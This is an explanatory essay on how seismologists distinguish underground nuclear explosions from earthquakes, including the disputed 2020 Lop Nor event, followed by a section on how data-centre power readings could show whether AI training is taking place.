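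Xu, Ni and colleagues, in *Effects of Secondary Sources of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (2021), conclude that the magnitude comparison failed for the first five North Korean tests and worked for the sixth. They put the critical size at about mb 5. Their conclusion matches the early line much better than the revised one. The first three tests were still unusual in having higher Ms values than other explosions of similar mb, as Selby notes in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015).

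### Why more stations can make a wrong answer look certain

Averaging over many stations reduces random noise, but it can't remove an error that all the stations share. If the rock around the source is unusual, every station's reading shifts together. Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, proposed a test that allows for this:

Z = [(Ms − mb) + 1.4] / √(0.15 + 0.1/n).

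Explosions have an average Ms − mb of −1.4 in this test. The 0.15 is the variance of the shared error, the 0.1 is the variance of the noise at one station, and n is the number of stations. Analysts start by assuming the event is an explosion, and a large Z is evidence against that.

The calculation for the 2009 North Korean test used an mb of 4.62 and an Ms of 3.687 from 27 stations. The numerator is then 0.467, the denominator is 0.392, and Z is about 1.2. An explosion would produce a Z at least that large 12 percent of the time, so the test does not rule out an explosion. The usual formula left out the shared error. Without it, the denominator shrinks to 0.061 and Z rises to 7.7, which would have led analysts to rule out an explosion with near certainty, even with the better slope of 1. Adding stations would have made them more confident in this wrong conclusion.

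Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, had reached a similar result with a different calibration set of 59 Soviet, Chinese and French explosions and 129 earthquakes and mining events. They left the 2009 test out of the calibration and got 15 percent, compared with 12 percent in the later calculation.

The test with 27 stations also gives a threshold close to the revised line. If analysts accept a 2.5 percent risk of screening out an explosion, they can screen out events whose Ms − mb is above −1.4 + 1.96 × 0.392, or about −0.63.

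### Known failures

The explosion and earthquake populations may merge below about mb 4.5. Seismologists have seen this in data, and Stevens and Day reproduced it in a 1985 model. Part of the reason may be that small earthquakes are brief, so they emit one-second waves at almost full strength, and explosions lose most of the advantage they get from being brief. Bowers and Selby point out that the model left out the release of stress stored in the rock.

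Some evidence from Nevada suggests the opposite. In 2006 Bonner and colleagues measured Ms at whatever period the Rayleigh waves were strongest, and found that the gap between explosions and earthquakes around the test site widened at small magnitudes. But in 1976 William Peppin could not separate Nevada explosions from earthquakes when he compared P waves of about one second with 12-second Rayleigh waves, using records from stations 200 to 300 km away.

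The North Korean tests do not settle whether the Ms − mb values of explosions and earthquakes converge at small magnitudes. Ms − mb was −1.11 for the smallest test, in 2006; between −0.89 and −0.97 for the next four tests; and −1.16 for the largest. If the values converged steadily, the smallest test would have been the most like an earthquake, but it was not. The comparison is rough because the 2006 values come from a different analysis.

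Small events may produce no usable Rayleigh waves. Those from an explosion of about mb 4.5 are usually so weak that only stations at regional distances record them. At those distances, the strongest surface waves often have periods well under 20 seconds, which the standard formula excludes. Marshall and Basham published corrections for other periods in 1972. The IDC's bulletin linked P waves from 21 stations to the 2003 Lop Nor earthquake but gave no Ms value. Selby and others later used the 1972 method to measure Rayleigh waves at 12 stations, which gave the Ms of 3.63 in the table.

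Surface waves from a large earthquake may last for many hours and can also hide those from another event. Pakistan's second announced test, on 30 May 1998, came about half an hour after an earthquake in Afghanistan whose surface waves hid those from the test.

Analysts or software may also attach Rayleigh waves to the wrong event. The NEIC's bulletin did this for the Indian test of 1998, and the error misled several researchers. Such mistakes are dangerous because waves from a larger earthquake raise Ms and move an explosion towards the earthquake side of the line. The IDC matches waves to events automatically, and Condon, Keeble and Selby (2022) found in *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin* that its software can match signals from sources more than 100 degrees away with closer events. Measuring the direction the waves came from helps to catch such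 errors.

An average can also mislead when stations are badly placed, because an earthquake sends strong Rayleigh waves in some directions and very weak ones in others. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2010), in *Isolating Source Information in mb and Ms with Model-Based Corrections*, give the example of an earthquake with four stations in weak directions and one in a strong direction. Suppose the four record an Ms of 3.0 and the fifth records 4.0, with an mb of 4.5. The average Ms of 3.2 is far below the revised line, which is at 3.86 for this mb, so the earthquake looks like an explosion. Anderson and colleagues suggest using the highest station value, which would screen out the earthquake here. However, a single wrongly matched signal could then decide the result.

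Shallow thrust earthquakes on faults sloping at about 45 degrees are the hardest natural events for this method. They push the ground upward at every distant station, as an explosion does. If the source is very shallow, the P wave that reflects off the ground above it merges with the direct P wave and raises mb. The Rayleigh waves can also nearly vanish at some periods, which lowers Ms. The Lop Nor earthquake was of this type, on a fault sloping at 40 degrees. To confirm that it was an earthquake, Selby and others had to model its surface waves at 16 stations, most of them outside the treaty network, and check the answer against complete records from a station about 250 km away.

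Deep earthquakes also have a low Ms for their mb, because deeper sources produce weaker surface waves. The magnitude comparison therefore usually can't rule them out as possible explosions. The magnitudes from Pakistan's nuclear testing, for example, would also have fitted an earthquake deep beneath the crust, so analysts needed an independent estimate of depth.

### Estimating depth

No country could place a bomb 10 km underground, so an event that analysts can confidently place deeper than that is natural. The early IDC rule required 97.5 percent confidence and added an allowance, such as 20 km, for errors in the model of the Earth, so an event's estimated depth had to be well over 10 km before analysts could set it aside. Bowers and Selby report that about 15 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin met this standard.

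Arrival times at distant stations provide little information about depth, because a change in depth looks almost the same as a change in the time of the event. P waves leave the source steeply downward on their way to those stations. If the source is in rock where they travel at 6 km a second, moving it 10 km deeper makes them arrive about 1.5 seconds earlier at all of those stations. The shift differs by only about 0.15 seconds between the nearer and farther ones, so an analyst can cancel nearly all of it by assuming that the event happened 1.5 seconds later. A station close to the source helps distinguish depth from event time, because the waves that reach it travel upward or sideways and arrive later from a deeper source, but few suspicious events have a station that close. Even with times from regional stations, depth estimates for sources shallower than 50 km tend to be unreliable.

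Reflections from the ground above the source are a better guide to depth. Part of the P wave travels up, reflects off the surface and follows the direct P wave down as an echo called pP. Another echo, sP, goes up as an S wave and turns into a P wave when it reflects. For a source 10 km deep in the same rock, pP arrives about 3 seconds after P, and sP a little over 4 seconds after P. These delays hardly depend on when the event happened, so they avoid the trade-off.

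For a source 1 km deep, the pP delay is only about 0.3 seconds, so the echo merges with the P wave. Echoes from deeper sources are often hard to recognise among other arrivals. When analysts find likely echoes at three or more distant stations, they can compare the echoes' strengths with those expected from fault slip at the proposed depth. Finding and comparing echoes takes time. In *Constraining shallow seismic event depth via synthetic modeling for Expert Technical Analysis*, Rozhkov, Stachnik and colleagues (2015) say that the IDC mostly needs special analysis to determine depth thoroughly.

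A lack of echoes can also point to a shallow source. Most distant records of Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998 were unusually complicated, but three stations, in Australia, Antarctica and the United States, recorded simple P waves. An earthquake 5 km deep or more should have added visible echoes at those stations, so the source was probably shallow and not the deep earthquake that the magnitudes would have allowed.

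The same principle works under water, where conditions are simpler. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, the larger of two explosions left gaps in the recorded spectrum near 6 and 12 Hz. The sea surface turns a reflected wave upside down, so the echo cancels the direct wave at frequencies where it lags by a whole number of cycles. In water 120 metres deep, sound from the sea floor takes 0.16 seconds to go up and come back, so an explosion there should leave gaps at about 6 and 12.5 Hz. The recorded gaps match these, which places the explosion on the sea floor.

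A clear short-period Rayleigh wave (Rg) at about 0.5 to 1 Hz usually means the source is less than 3 km deep. Rg fades quickly with distance, and stations more than 150 km away rarely record it. North Korea's 2006 test was an exception. A Chinese station about 370 km away recorded clear Rg waves from it, but none from a nearby earthquake in the middle of the crust.

Longer surface waves can also help estimate depth. An earthquake's Rayleigh waves may be missing at a particular period that depends on the earthquake's depth and the angle of its fault. Selby and others used this effect to estimate that the Lop Nor earthquake was about 6 km deep. The screening rule could not have screened out an earthquake that shallow, even if the IDC had measured its depth exactly. Many natural earthquakes are shallower than 10 km, so a shallow depth does not show that an event was an explosion. For the 2006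 test, the Rg waves, the simple P waves and the directions of first motion were all consistent with an explosion, but they did not formally exclude a shallow earthquake.

### Using magnitude and depth together

Since the two tests fail in different cases, Anderson and Selby suggest combining them. Each gives a p-value, the probability that an explosion would look at least as natural as the event does. For two independent tests, Fisher's method gives a combined value of

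p = p₁p₂ [1 − ln(p₁p₂)].

If the magnitudes and the depth each give a p-value of 0.04, the combined value is 0.012. At a 2.5 percent threshold, neither test alone would screen the event out, but the combination would. Tippett's method does not add up weak evidence from the two tests. It uses only the smaller p-value, which would have to be below about 0.013 at the same overall threshold, so it would keep the event.

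The IDC's routine system screens out an event if any one of its active scores is positive, rather than combining evidence in this way (Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, 2025). The scores cover depth, the two magnitudes and sound waves in the ocean. A single bad Ms is therefore enough to remove an event from the list.

The system is expected to screen out about 32 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin and to exclude another 35 percent because they are below mb 3.5. A further 19 percent have too little data for any score, and 14 percent remain after screening. At about 36,000 events a year, roughly 5,000 would remain after screening and nearly 7,000 would have too little data to score.

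Between 2012 and 2024, the system screened out about 95 percent of events above mb 6, but only 45 percent of those between mb 3.5 and 4. Of these smaller events, 38 percent had too little data. The IDC also computes a P-to-S score that might help with them, but it no longer uses the score for screening because it could screen out an explosion.

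## P-to-S amplitude ratios and the identification of small events

When a small event produces no measurable surface waves, stations within about 2,000 km may still record its P and S waves clearly. Explosions make relatively weak S waves, so analysts treat a high P-to-S amplitude ratio on the same record as a sign of a possible explosion.

### The return to nearby stations

American seismologists first studied regional records in the western United States, and their first results were discouraging. Then an experimental array of seismometers in Wyoming recorded clear P waves from presumed nuclear tests in Kazakhstan and Algeria, and research shifted to distant stations. Work on regional methods picked up again in the late 1970s. Bowers and Selby attribute this to the need to detect and identify tests below mb 4.

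The layout of the treaty's network also suits regional methods, because at least one station at regional distance from a source on land is likely to record it clearly.

Researchers first compared the strength of a single wave at different frequencies, but this could be ineffective. P-to-S amplitude ratios above 2 Hz worked better. These ratios can also help identify mine tremors, which look like explosions on many of the older tests. For mine tremors, analysts combine the ratio with the direction of first motion and with modelling of the waves.

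### Pn, Pg, Sn and Lg

A regional record usually contains two kinds of P wave and two kinds of S wave, because some of the energy stays in the Earth's crust and some travels through the top of the mantle below it. The arrival times here are for a shallow source 400 km away and a crust 35 km thick:

| Wave | Type | Path | Typical speed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pn | P | Down to the top of the mantle, along it and back up | 8 km/s | 58 s |
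| Pg | P | Through the crust | 6 km/s | 67 s |
| Sn | S | Like Pn | 4.5 km/s | 101 s |
| Lg | S | Through the crust, reflecting many times between top and bottom | 3.5 km/s | 114 s |

Some of these waves may be missing. Lg fades quickly under oceans, where the crust is too thin to carry it. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) reports Pn, Pg and Lg but no visible Sn at four stations roughly 370 to 440 km from North Korea's test site. Pg was the strongest P wave at some of these stations, while Pn was just as strong at others. A ratio that works well in one region may therefore work poorly in another.

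### Calculating the ratio

The experimental scheme that Bowers and Selby describe for the IDC uses stations about 330 to 1,900 km from the source. The software filters the record to keep only frequencies between 6 and 8 Hz. It then uses the expected arrival times to mark out a stretch of the record for each wave, and measures the amplitude there. Each wave has to stand out clearly enough from the background noise. The software divides Pn by whichever of Sn and Lg is larger, and corrects for the path:

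R = log₁₀(Pn / S_max) − c,

where c is the average value of log₁₀(Pn / S_max) for earthquakes whose waves reached the same station by a similar path. Suppose Pn has an amplitude of 30, Sn 12 and Lg 20. The ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.18. If earthquakes in the area usually give a ratio of 0.5, c is −0.30 and R is 0.48. The event's P wave is then three times as strong, relative to its S wave, as an ordinary earthquake's.

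The correction matters because rock can absorb S waves more than P waves, or the reverse. Without it, an earthquake whose S waves crossed rock that strongly absorbs them would look like an explosion. For places with few past earthquakes, the scheme estimates c by kriging, an interpolation method that gives nearby data more weight. Where there are no data, c is the global average for earthquakes.

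In a simplified case with one past earthquake, the weight of the local value decreases as e^(−d/L), where d is the distance from that earthquake and L is a fixed length. The IDC's designers estimated L at 5 to 7 degrees, or about 550 to 780 km. If L is 600 km and the earthquake is 300 km away, the weight is 0.61. If the local value is −0.30 and the global average is −0.10, c becomes −0.22, and R for the same event drops from 0.48 to 0.40.

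Another approach calculates the expected spectrum of each wave from a model of an earthquake and of the rock along the path. It gives analysts a starting estimate for regions where they have no past events, and they can refine it by kriging as data accumulate. With either approach, analysts still have to assume how widely explosions vary. They can base that assumption only on past tests, which a secret test might not resemble.

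Measurements from a single station can also be far off. P waves from the same distant event varied in amplitude by a factor of up to eight across the NORSAR array in Norway, while S waves varied little. P waves varied by a factor of 20 across a network in Kyrgyzstan. A factor of eight shifts R by 0.9, almost twice the gap between the explosion-like event and the average earthquake in the worked example. Averaging over stations reduces this scatter, and if the errors are independent, the average of 16 stations has a quarter of the error of one station.

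Averaging doesn't help if the software measures the wrong waves. In at least one automatic analysis of Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998, the software matched the wrong P and S waves to the explosion, and the P-to-S ratio appeared to fail.

### Why the frequency matters

Fisk's conjecture, that an explosion's S waves have a lower corner frequency than its P waves, gives a simple formula for the effect of frequency. The P-to-S ratio at frequency f exceeds its low-frequency value by a factor of

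G = [1 + (v f / f_P)²] / [1 + (f / f_P)²],

where f_P is the corner frequency of the P wave and v is the speed of P waves divided by that of S waves, about 1.7. With f_P at 4 Hz, G is 1.1 at 1 Hz, 1.4 at 2 Hz, 1.9 at 4 Hz and 2.5 at 8 Hz. Records below about 2 Hz therefore miss most of the effect.

The method should then work only at frequencies near or above the explosion's corner frequency, so small explosions should be harder to identify. In the same rock and at the same depth, the corner frequency is roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of the yield. If a 10-kiloton test has its corner at 4 Hz, a 10-ton explosion has its corner at 40 Hz, and G at 8 Hz is only 1.07.

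Using higher frequencies isn't always possible, because rock absorbs them faster. A wave of frequency f that travels for t seconds keeps a fraction e^(−πft/Q) of its amplitude, where Q is higher for rock that absorbs less. If Q is 1,000 and the wave travels for 90 seconds, in which time Pn covers about 700 km, a 2 Hz wave keeps 57 percent of its amplitude, a 10 Hz wave 6 percent and an 18 Hz wave 0.6 percent.

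The evidence doesn't fit the conjecture perfectly. For India's 1998 test, P-to-S ratios were effective even between 0.5 and 2 Hz. That test was fairly large, so its corner frequency was probably low, but the result still suggests that something besides corner frequencies affects the ratio.

North Korea's tests show the effect of frequency more clearly. Kitov and Rozhkov compared all six tests with six small events that followed the last two tests and appeared to be aftershocks. The largest of these events had an mb of 4.1, and the others had magnitudes between 2.4 and 3.4. At a South Korean station, Lg almost vanished from the explosion records at high frequencies but dominated the aftershock records. The difference in the Pg-to-Lg ratio between explosions and aftershocks grew with frequency at every station.

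Between 6 and 12 Hz at a Russian station, the aftershocks were about 145 standard deviations from the average explosion. That standard deviation was calculated from only five tests, because the station wasn't operating in 2006. The tests also took place within a few kilometres of one another, so their waves followed almost the same path. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how far an explosion in another country would lie from the earthquakes around it. Kitov and Rozhkov warn against extending the result to ordinary earthquakes, even in the same area.

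### Tests at short range

Identifying small explosions seems to require high frequencies, which stations closer to the source can use. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes near Mount St. Helens* describes a test with 23 borehole explosions of local magnitude (ML) 0.9 to 2.3 and 406 earthquakes of ML 1 to 3.3. Up to 95 seismographs recorded them, mostly from less than 120 km away. About 3,000 simpler sensors also recorded each explosion.

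Frequencies of about 10 to 18 Hz worked better than lower or narrower bands. With the median ratio from at least 16 stations, the method identified at least 98 percent of the explosions and misclassified at most 6.3 percent of the earthquakes as explosions. It did worse with fewer stations, especially with four or fewer. Magnitude and depth had little influence on the ratio. Stations that gave unusual readings for earthquakes tended to give similarly unusual ones for explosions, so a monitor could learn a correction from earthquakes alone.

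The good result at 10 to 18 Hz is a little surprising if Fisk's conjecture holds for explosions this small, because simple scaling from nuclear tests would put the small explosions' corner frequencies well above that band. Fisk developed the conjecture for nuclear tests in hard rock, and it is probably an incomplete guide to small chemical charges in boreholes.

Even if the method identified all 23 explosions correctly, its true miss rate could be as high as 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With a false-alarm rate of 6.3 percent, 20,000 earthquakes a year would produce about 1,260 false alarms. Few countries that a monitor might suspect would allow 16 foreign stations within 120 km of a test site.

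Another measure for small events is the difference between local magnitude and coda magnitude (ML − MC). Local magnitude is based on the strongest shaking at nearby stations, and coda magnitude on how long the shaking takes to die away. Shaking from a shallow source lasts longer relative to its peak because more of the energy is trapped and scattered near the surface, so ML − MC is usually lower for explosions than for deeper earthquakes. It measures depth more than the type of source, so a very shallow earthquake can still look like an explosion.

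### Adding machine learning

Researchers have used neural networks for this task for decades. In 1990 Dowla and colleagues trained one on the strength of Pn, Pg and Lg at different frequencies, and it correctly labelled 97 percent of events from around the Nevada test site. In 2019 Linville and colleagues reached 99 percent with networks that worked from spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a record change over time. High scores like these may not carry over to another region, because a network can learn where or at what time of day a mine blasts instead of anything about explosions.

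*Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares three models for telling explosions from earthquakes. The first is a neural network that uses 50 seconds of ground motion from a single station, the second uses only the P-to-S ratio at 10 to 18 Hz, and the third combines the two. The data came from 90 chemical explosions and nearly 300 earthquakes in four parts of the western United States, recorded within 250 km.

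They evaluated each model by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen explosion record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen earthquake record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the test records came from the same regions as the training records, the network's AUC was 0.99 with or without the P-to-S ratio. The ratio alone had an AUC of 0.872, so the earthquake record got the higher score in about one in eight random pairs.

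Kong and colleagues then trained the models on three regions and tested them on the fourth, repeating this for each region. The network did much worse than before and the ratio only slightly worse. The combined model did best in all four cases, but still scored well below its earlier result. Adding ML − MC helped slightly, but they had few measurements of it.

The score of 0.99 probably overstates what the network had learned. To balance the data, the researchers cut 21 slightly shifted copies from each explosion record, producing about 178,000 samples from only 90 explosions. A random split can put records of the same explosion in both the training set and the test set. Holding back a whole region for testing avoids this, and the lower scores from that test better indicate how the method would perform in a new region.

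Some of the labels were also wrong. Of 76 events that the US Geological Survey had reported near California's Salton Sea, six were borehole shots labelled as earthquakes. Kong and colleagues knew this because the survey team had set off the shots. A monitor wouldn't have that check for a foreign mine.

Mapping which parts of each record most affected the network's decision showed that it used mainly high-frequency P waves and low-frequency S waves. A seismologist would look at broadly the same features, which makes it less likely that the network was relying only on coincidental differences in where and when the events occurred.

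### The event of 22 June 2020

The US accusation against China in February 2026 depends on a P-to-S comparison for a very small 2020 event recorded at long range. According to WBHM, the station was about 450 miles (720 km) from Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. The nearest events of known type were much larger. Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, counts ten documented Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, while the 2020 event had a magnitude of 2.75.

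**The American case.** US officials said that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. On 23 February, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state who had released the time and magnitude six days earlier, gave more details in Geneva. According to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, he named the station as Makanchi, in Kazakhstan, and called the event a "probable explosion". He had earlier sounded more certain, saying there was very little possibility that it was anything else.

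The Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as basing this on "comparisons between historic explosions and earthquakes". He also said the signals indicated a single explosion and were not typical of mining. Mines usually set off many charges a fraction of a second apart, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the waves. That argument can help rule out an ordinary mine blast, but not an earthquake or a single chemical charge.

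On 6 February the test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, said that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February, after Yeaw gave the time, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small events at 09:18 UTC that day. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change hard to explain. But the two statements are compatible, because a network can detect an event that is too small to identify. The CTBTO's network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the organisation said these events were far below that.

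The published coordinates are also hard to reconcile with the American account. Osugi puts them more than 100 km from the test site. They are about 60 km from each other, so if they are accurate, the two events could not have occurred in the same cavity. But the CTBTO gave no error margins, and a 5-degree error in the measured direction of a wave at Makanchi would move the estimated source by about 60 km.

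NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation, found an explosion-like pattern of strong P waves relative to S waves. Liang quotes its warning that "the precise epicentral location cannot be tightly constrained". That uncertainty also affects the P-to-S ratio, because the correction for the waves' path depends on where they started. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated the size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that it was perhaps tens of tons, and that a cavity could have hidden an explosion of hundreds of tons or more.

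The path correction is also weak because seismologists worked it out for a station 24 km from the one the IDC uses at Makanchi, and P waves can change a good deal over that distance. If Fisk's conjecture applies, the corner frequencies of an explosion of about 10 tons would also do little to raise its P-to-S ratio at the frequencies that survive a 700 km journey. An explosion-like ratio from such a small event is still evidence for an explosion, but weaker evidence than the same ratio from a large event recorded at many stations.

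In a thread of 25 February, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the seismologist Steven Gibbons examined the record the United States had released. He noticed a signal about 10 seconds before the one that US analysts had lined up with the Pn waves of earthquakes. The two signals came from similar directions. He had not yet reached a conclusion about the source.

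The earlier signal may well be the first of the CTBTO's two events. If so, its later waves overlap with the second event's P and S waves, and the P-to-S ratio depends partly on how the analyst separates them. Any account of the event therefore has to include both signals.

SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by a German research institute in August, suggests that the second signal could have come from the explosion's cavity collapsing 12 seconds later. This would fit Yeaw's claim of a single explosion. To allow for muffling by the cavity, SWP multiplies a US estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40, which gives 200 to 400 tons. That calculation assumes the explosion was muffled without showing that it was, and SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive. SWP also places the source beneath the test site, which the CTBTO's coordinates don't support. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*,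 an excerpt from an article in *Science*, notes that two closely spaced jolts can also be earthquakes.

China repeated its denial on 25 February 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). It has also said that the United States wants an excuse to resume its own tests. China did not offer another explanation for the signals in these statements, but this does not help determine their source, since an innocent state might not know what caused two tiny tremors six years earlier.

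Michigan Public (2026) reported that the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis searched public seismic data for that day and found no sign of an explosion near the site. He searched before Yeaw released the time of the event. Knowing the time would have made such a weak signal easier to find.

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Washington think tank CSIS compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in that tunnel area without leaving visible traces. The lack of visible change therefore only slightly weakens the American case.

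Rodgers and Bermudez also found a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km from the site, at 6:38 p.m. local time. This is almost certainly the event that the IDC's bulletin lists at 10:38 UTC with an mb of 3.87. It happened 80 minutes after the alleged test and was far larger, so it can't be the signal in dispute.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, looked for small events that the IDC might have missed. The method, waveform cross-correlation, slides the record of a known event along new data to find stretches with the same shape. It can detect signals too weak for ordinary detection software because it uses the whole waveform, not just a rise in amplitude.

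Kitov used 76 known events as templates and searched three days of data from a wide area around Lop Nor. The software found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the IDC's bulletin listed only the one at 10:38. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, and Kitov takes this as a sign that most came from mining and other industry. The alleged test, at 09:18, also falls in those hours.

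The search neither finds nor excludes a nuclear test. Kitov knew only the date of the accusation, did not single out the 09:18 signal, and notes that analysts still had to review the automatic detections. The method also works best when a template comes from very near the new event, which at regional distances means within a few kilometres. According to a 2020 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that Liang cites, templates from known test sites might reveal explosions of a few tons or less. Kitov took his templates from bulletin entries starting in 2003, seven years after China's last announced test.

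His results do show how many other small events occur in the area. Ten a day would be about 3,650 a year. If 1 percent of them happened to produce an explosion-like ratio at one station, that would be about 36 a year, and mine blasts could produce such a ratio more than 1 percent of the time.

A larger event near the same site, of mb 4.8 on 27 February 2022, was much easier to identify. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* that the event's waves at stations in central Asia looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. They had good signals from as far away as Alaska. More stations nearby might have made it possible to identify the 2020 event. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States permits near its Nevada site.

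## What power and heat readings show about a computing workload

Analysts had to judge the 2020 event near Lop Nor largely from one station 720 km away. Verifiers of limits on AI training could take measurements from much closer, since an agreement might let them attach meters to a data centre's grid connection, its racks or even its chips. An owner might also accept a power meter more readily than a code inspection, because the meter records only how much electricity the equipment uses. Training on many chips makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. But some inference does too, slow meters can't detect the rhythm, and operators now remove it from training for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

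### One training step across thousands of chips

The forward and backward passes of a training step keep each chip's arithmetic units busy, so the chip draws close to its maximum rated power, which is 700 watts for an H100. The chips then combine their gradients, the results of the backward pass, over the network before updating their weights. The arithmetic units do little work during this exchange, so power falls towards the idle level.

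No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so thousands of chips speed up and slow down together and their swings add up. For N identical chips, the largest possible swing at the grid connection is

ΔP = N (P_max − P_idle) / η,

where η is the share of grid power that reaches the chips. With 700 W at full power, about 100 W at idle and an η of 0.9, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) arrives at 667 W per H100, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 of them. It gives one to ten seconds as the usual length of a step.

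An analyst searching for this rhythm would break the power record down by frequency. If the chips compute for 80 percent of each step and wait for the other 20, the component that repeats once per step has an amplitude of (2/π) × sin(0.8π) × 66.7 MW, or about 25 MW. The rest of the swing goes into faster components at multiples of that frequency. The swing is usually smaller in real jobs because engineers try to send gradients while the chips are still computing, though they can rarely fit the whole exchange into that time.

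Training also has less frequent interruptions. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which work can resume after a fault, and most of the arithmetic stops during the save. A failed chip can stop the whole job, which must then restart from the last checkpoint. *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids* (Li, Mughees and colleagues, 2024) mentions several unplanned shutdowns during the 54-day training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. A complete power record of such a run would therefore show a fast ripple, deeper dips at fairly regular intervals, and occasional drops to near-idle power.

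### Swings in real clusters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, gave an early account of these swings. Tens of thousands of chips could change their power use at once when they were all waiting for a checkpoint or a data exchange, or when the job started or stopped. Meta described the swings as "on the order of tens of megawatts" and said they were straining the grid. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*, the cluster had 24,000 H100s and about 30 MW of computing equipment. By the formula, 24,000 H100s dropping from full power to idle would reduce power use by 16 MW, so Meta was probably loosely describing nearly all the chips changing at once.

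Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published a 200-second power record from a large training job on H100 servers in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). Power dropped sharply at intervals of less than a second to tens of seconds, and most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles of a third of a second to five seconds. They scaled the record so that its maximum is 1, which hides the size of the job, but they say swings in large clusters can reach hundreds of megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by 80 percent almost instantly when the chips pause computing to communicate.

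People outside the data centres have also detected this rhythm. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. This is encouraging for a verifier, but the investigators presumably knew there was a data centre nearby, and they were not asked to determine what it was computing.

Independent researchers still have few measurements from large sites, so *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) assumes three possible shapes for a training load: brief dips while the chips synchronise, bursts of computing separated by short idle gaps, and a sustained square wave. It adds that a faster ripple of 5 to 30 Hz may be superimposed on the high-power part of each cycle. A verifier who looked for only one of these shapes could miss a training run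 that produced another.

A sudden large drop in power use is poor evidence of AI training by itself. The Energy Systems Integration Group warned in July 2026 that an AI training cluster can reduce its power use by hundreds of megawatts instantly. But in July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid after a single fault on a transmission line, regardless of what the computers were doing.

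### Inference, simulation and mining

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip then spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so it draws less power and the phase usually lasts longer.

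Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded power ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, and 405 runs of inference. Within each small step of fine-tuning, the forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven stretch. When the job saved a checkpoint, power fell and levelled off near that of an idle chip. During continuous inference, power rose and fell as the work alternated between prefill and decode, but it did not return to idle.

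Inference can also make power rise and fall in a regular rhythm, so the depth of the dips may distinguish training from inference better than the presence of a rhythm. In some of the inference tests, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress. The requests started together and finished at about the same time, and a new group then replaced them, so the power pattern repeated at intervals close to the average time per request. A company processing a large batch of documents overnight could produce a similar pattern.

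Requests from the public arrive at irregular times, and the servers that handle them do not have to wait for one another, so the fluctuations in their power draw partly cancel. If 400 servers each fluctuate by 1 kW, the total fluctuation is 400 kW when they are in step but about 20 kW when they are independent, because independent fluctuations grow with the square root of the number of servers. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) similarly notes that the load of a site running inference depends on how far its chips synchronise.

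Wang and colleagues define two measures that could help to capture these differences, though they designed them for grid planning. One is the spectral entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K,

where pₖ is the share of the variation at frequency k and K is the number of frequencies. It is 0 if all the variation has a single frequency and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. If four frequencies out of 100 share it equally, H is log 4 / log 100, or 0.30. The other measure divides the steepest rises and falls of the combined power by the sum of the steepest rises and falls of the separate chips. A value near 1 means that the chips change together. A large training run should have low entropy and high synchronisation, but so might inference on a fixed number of requests.

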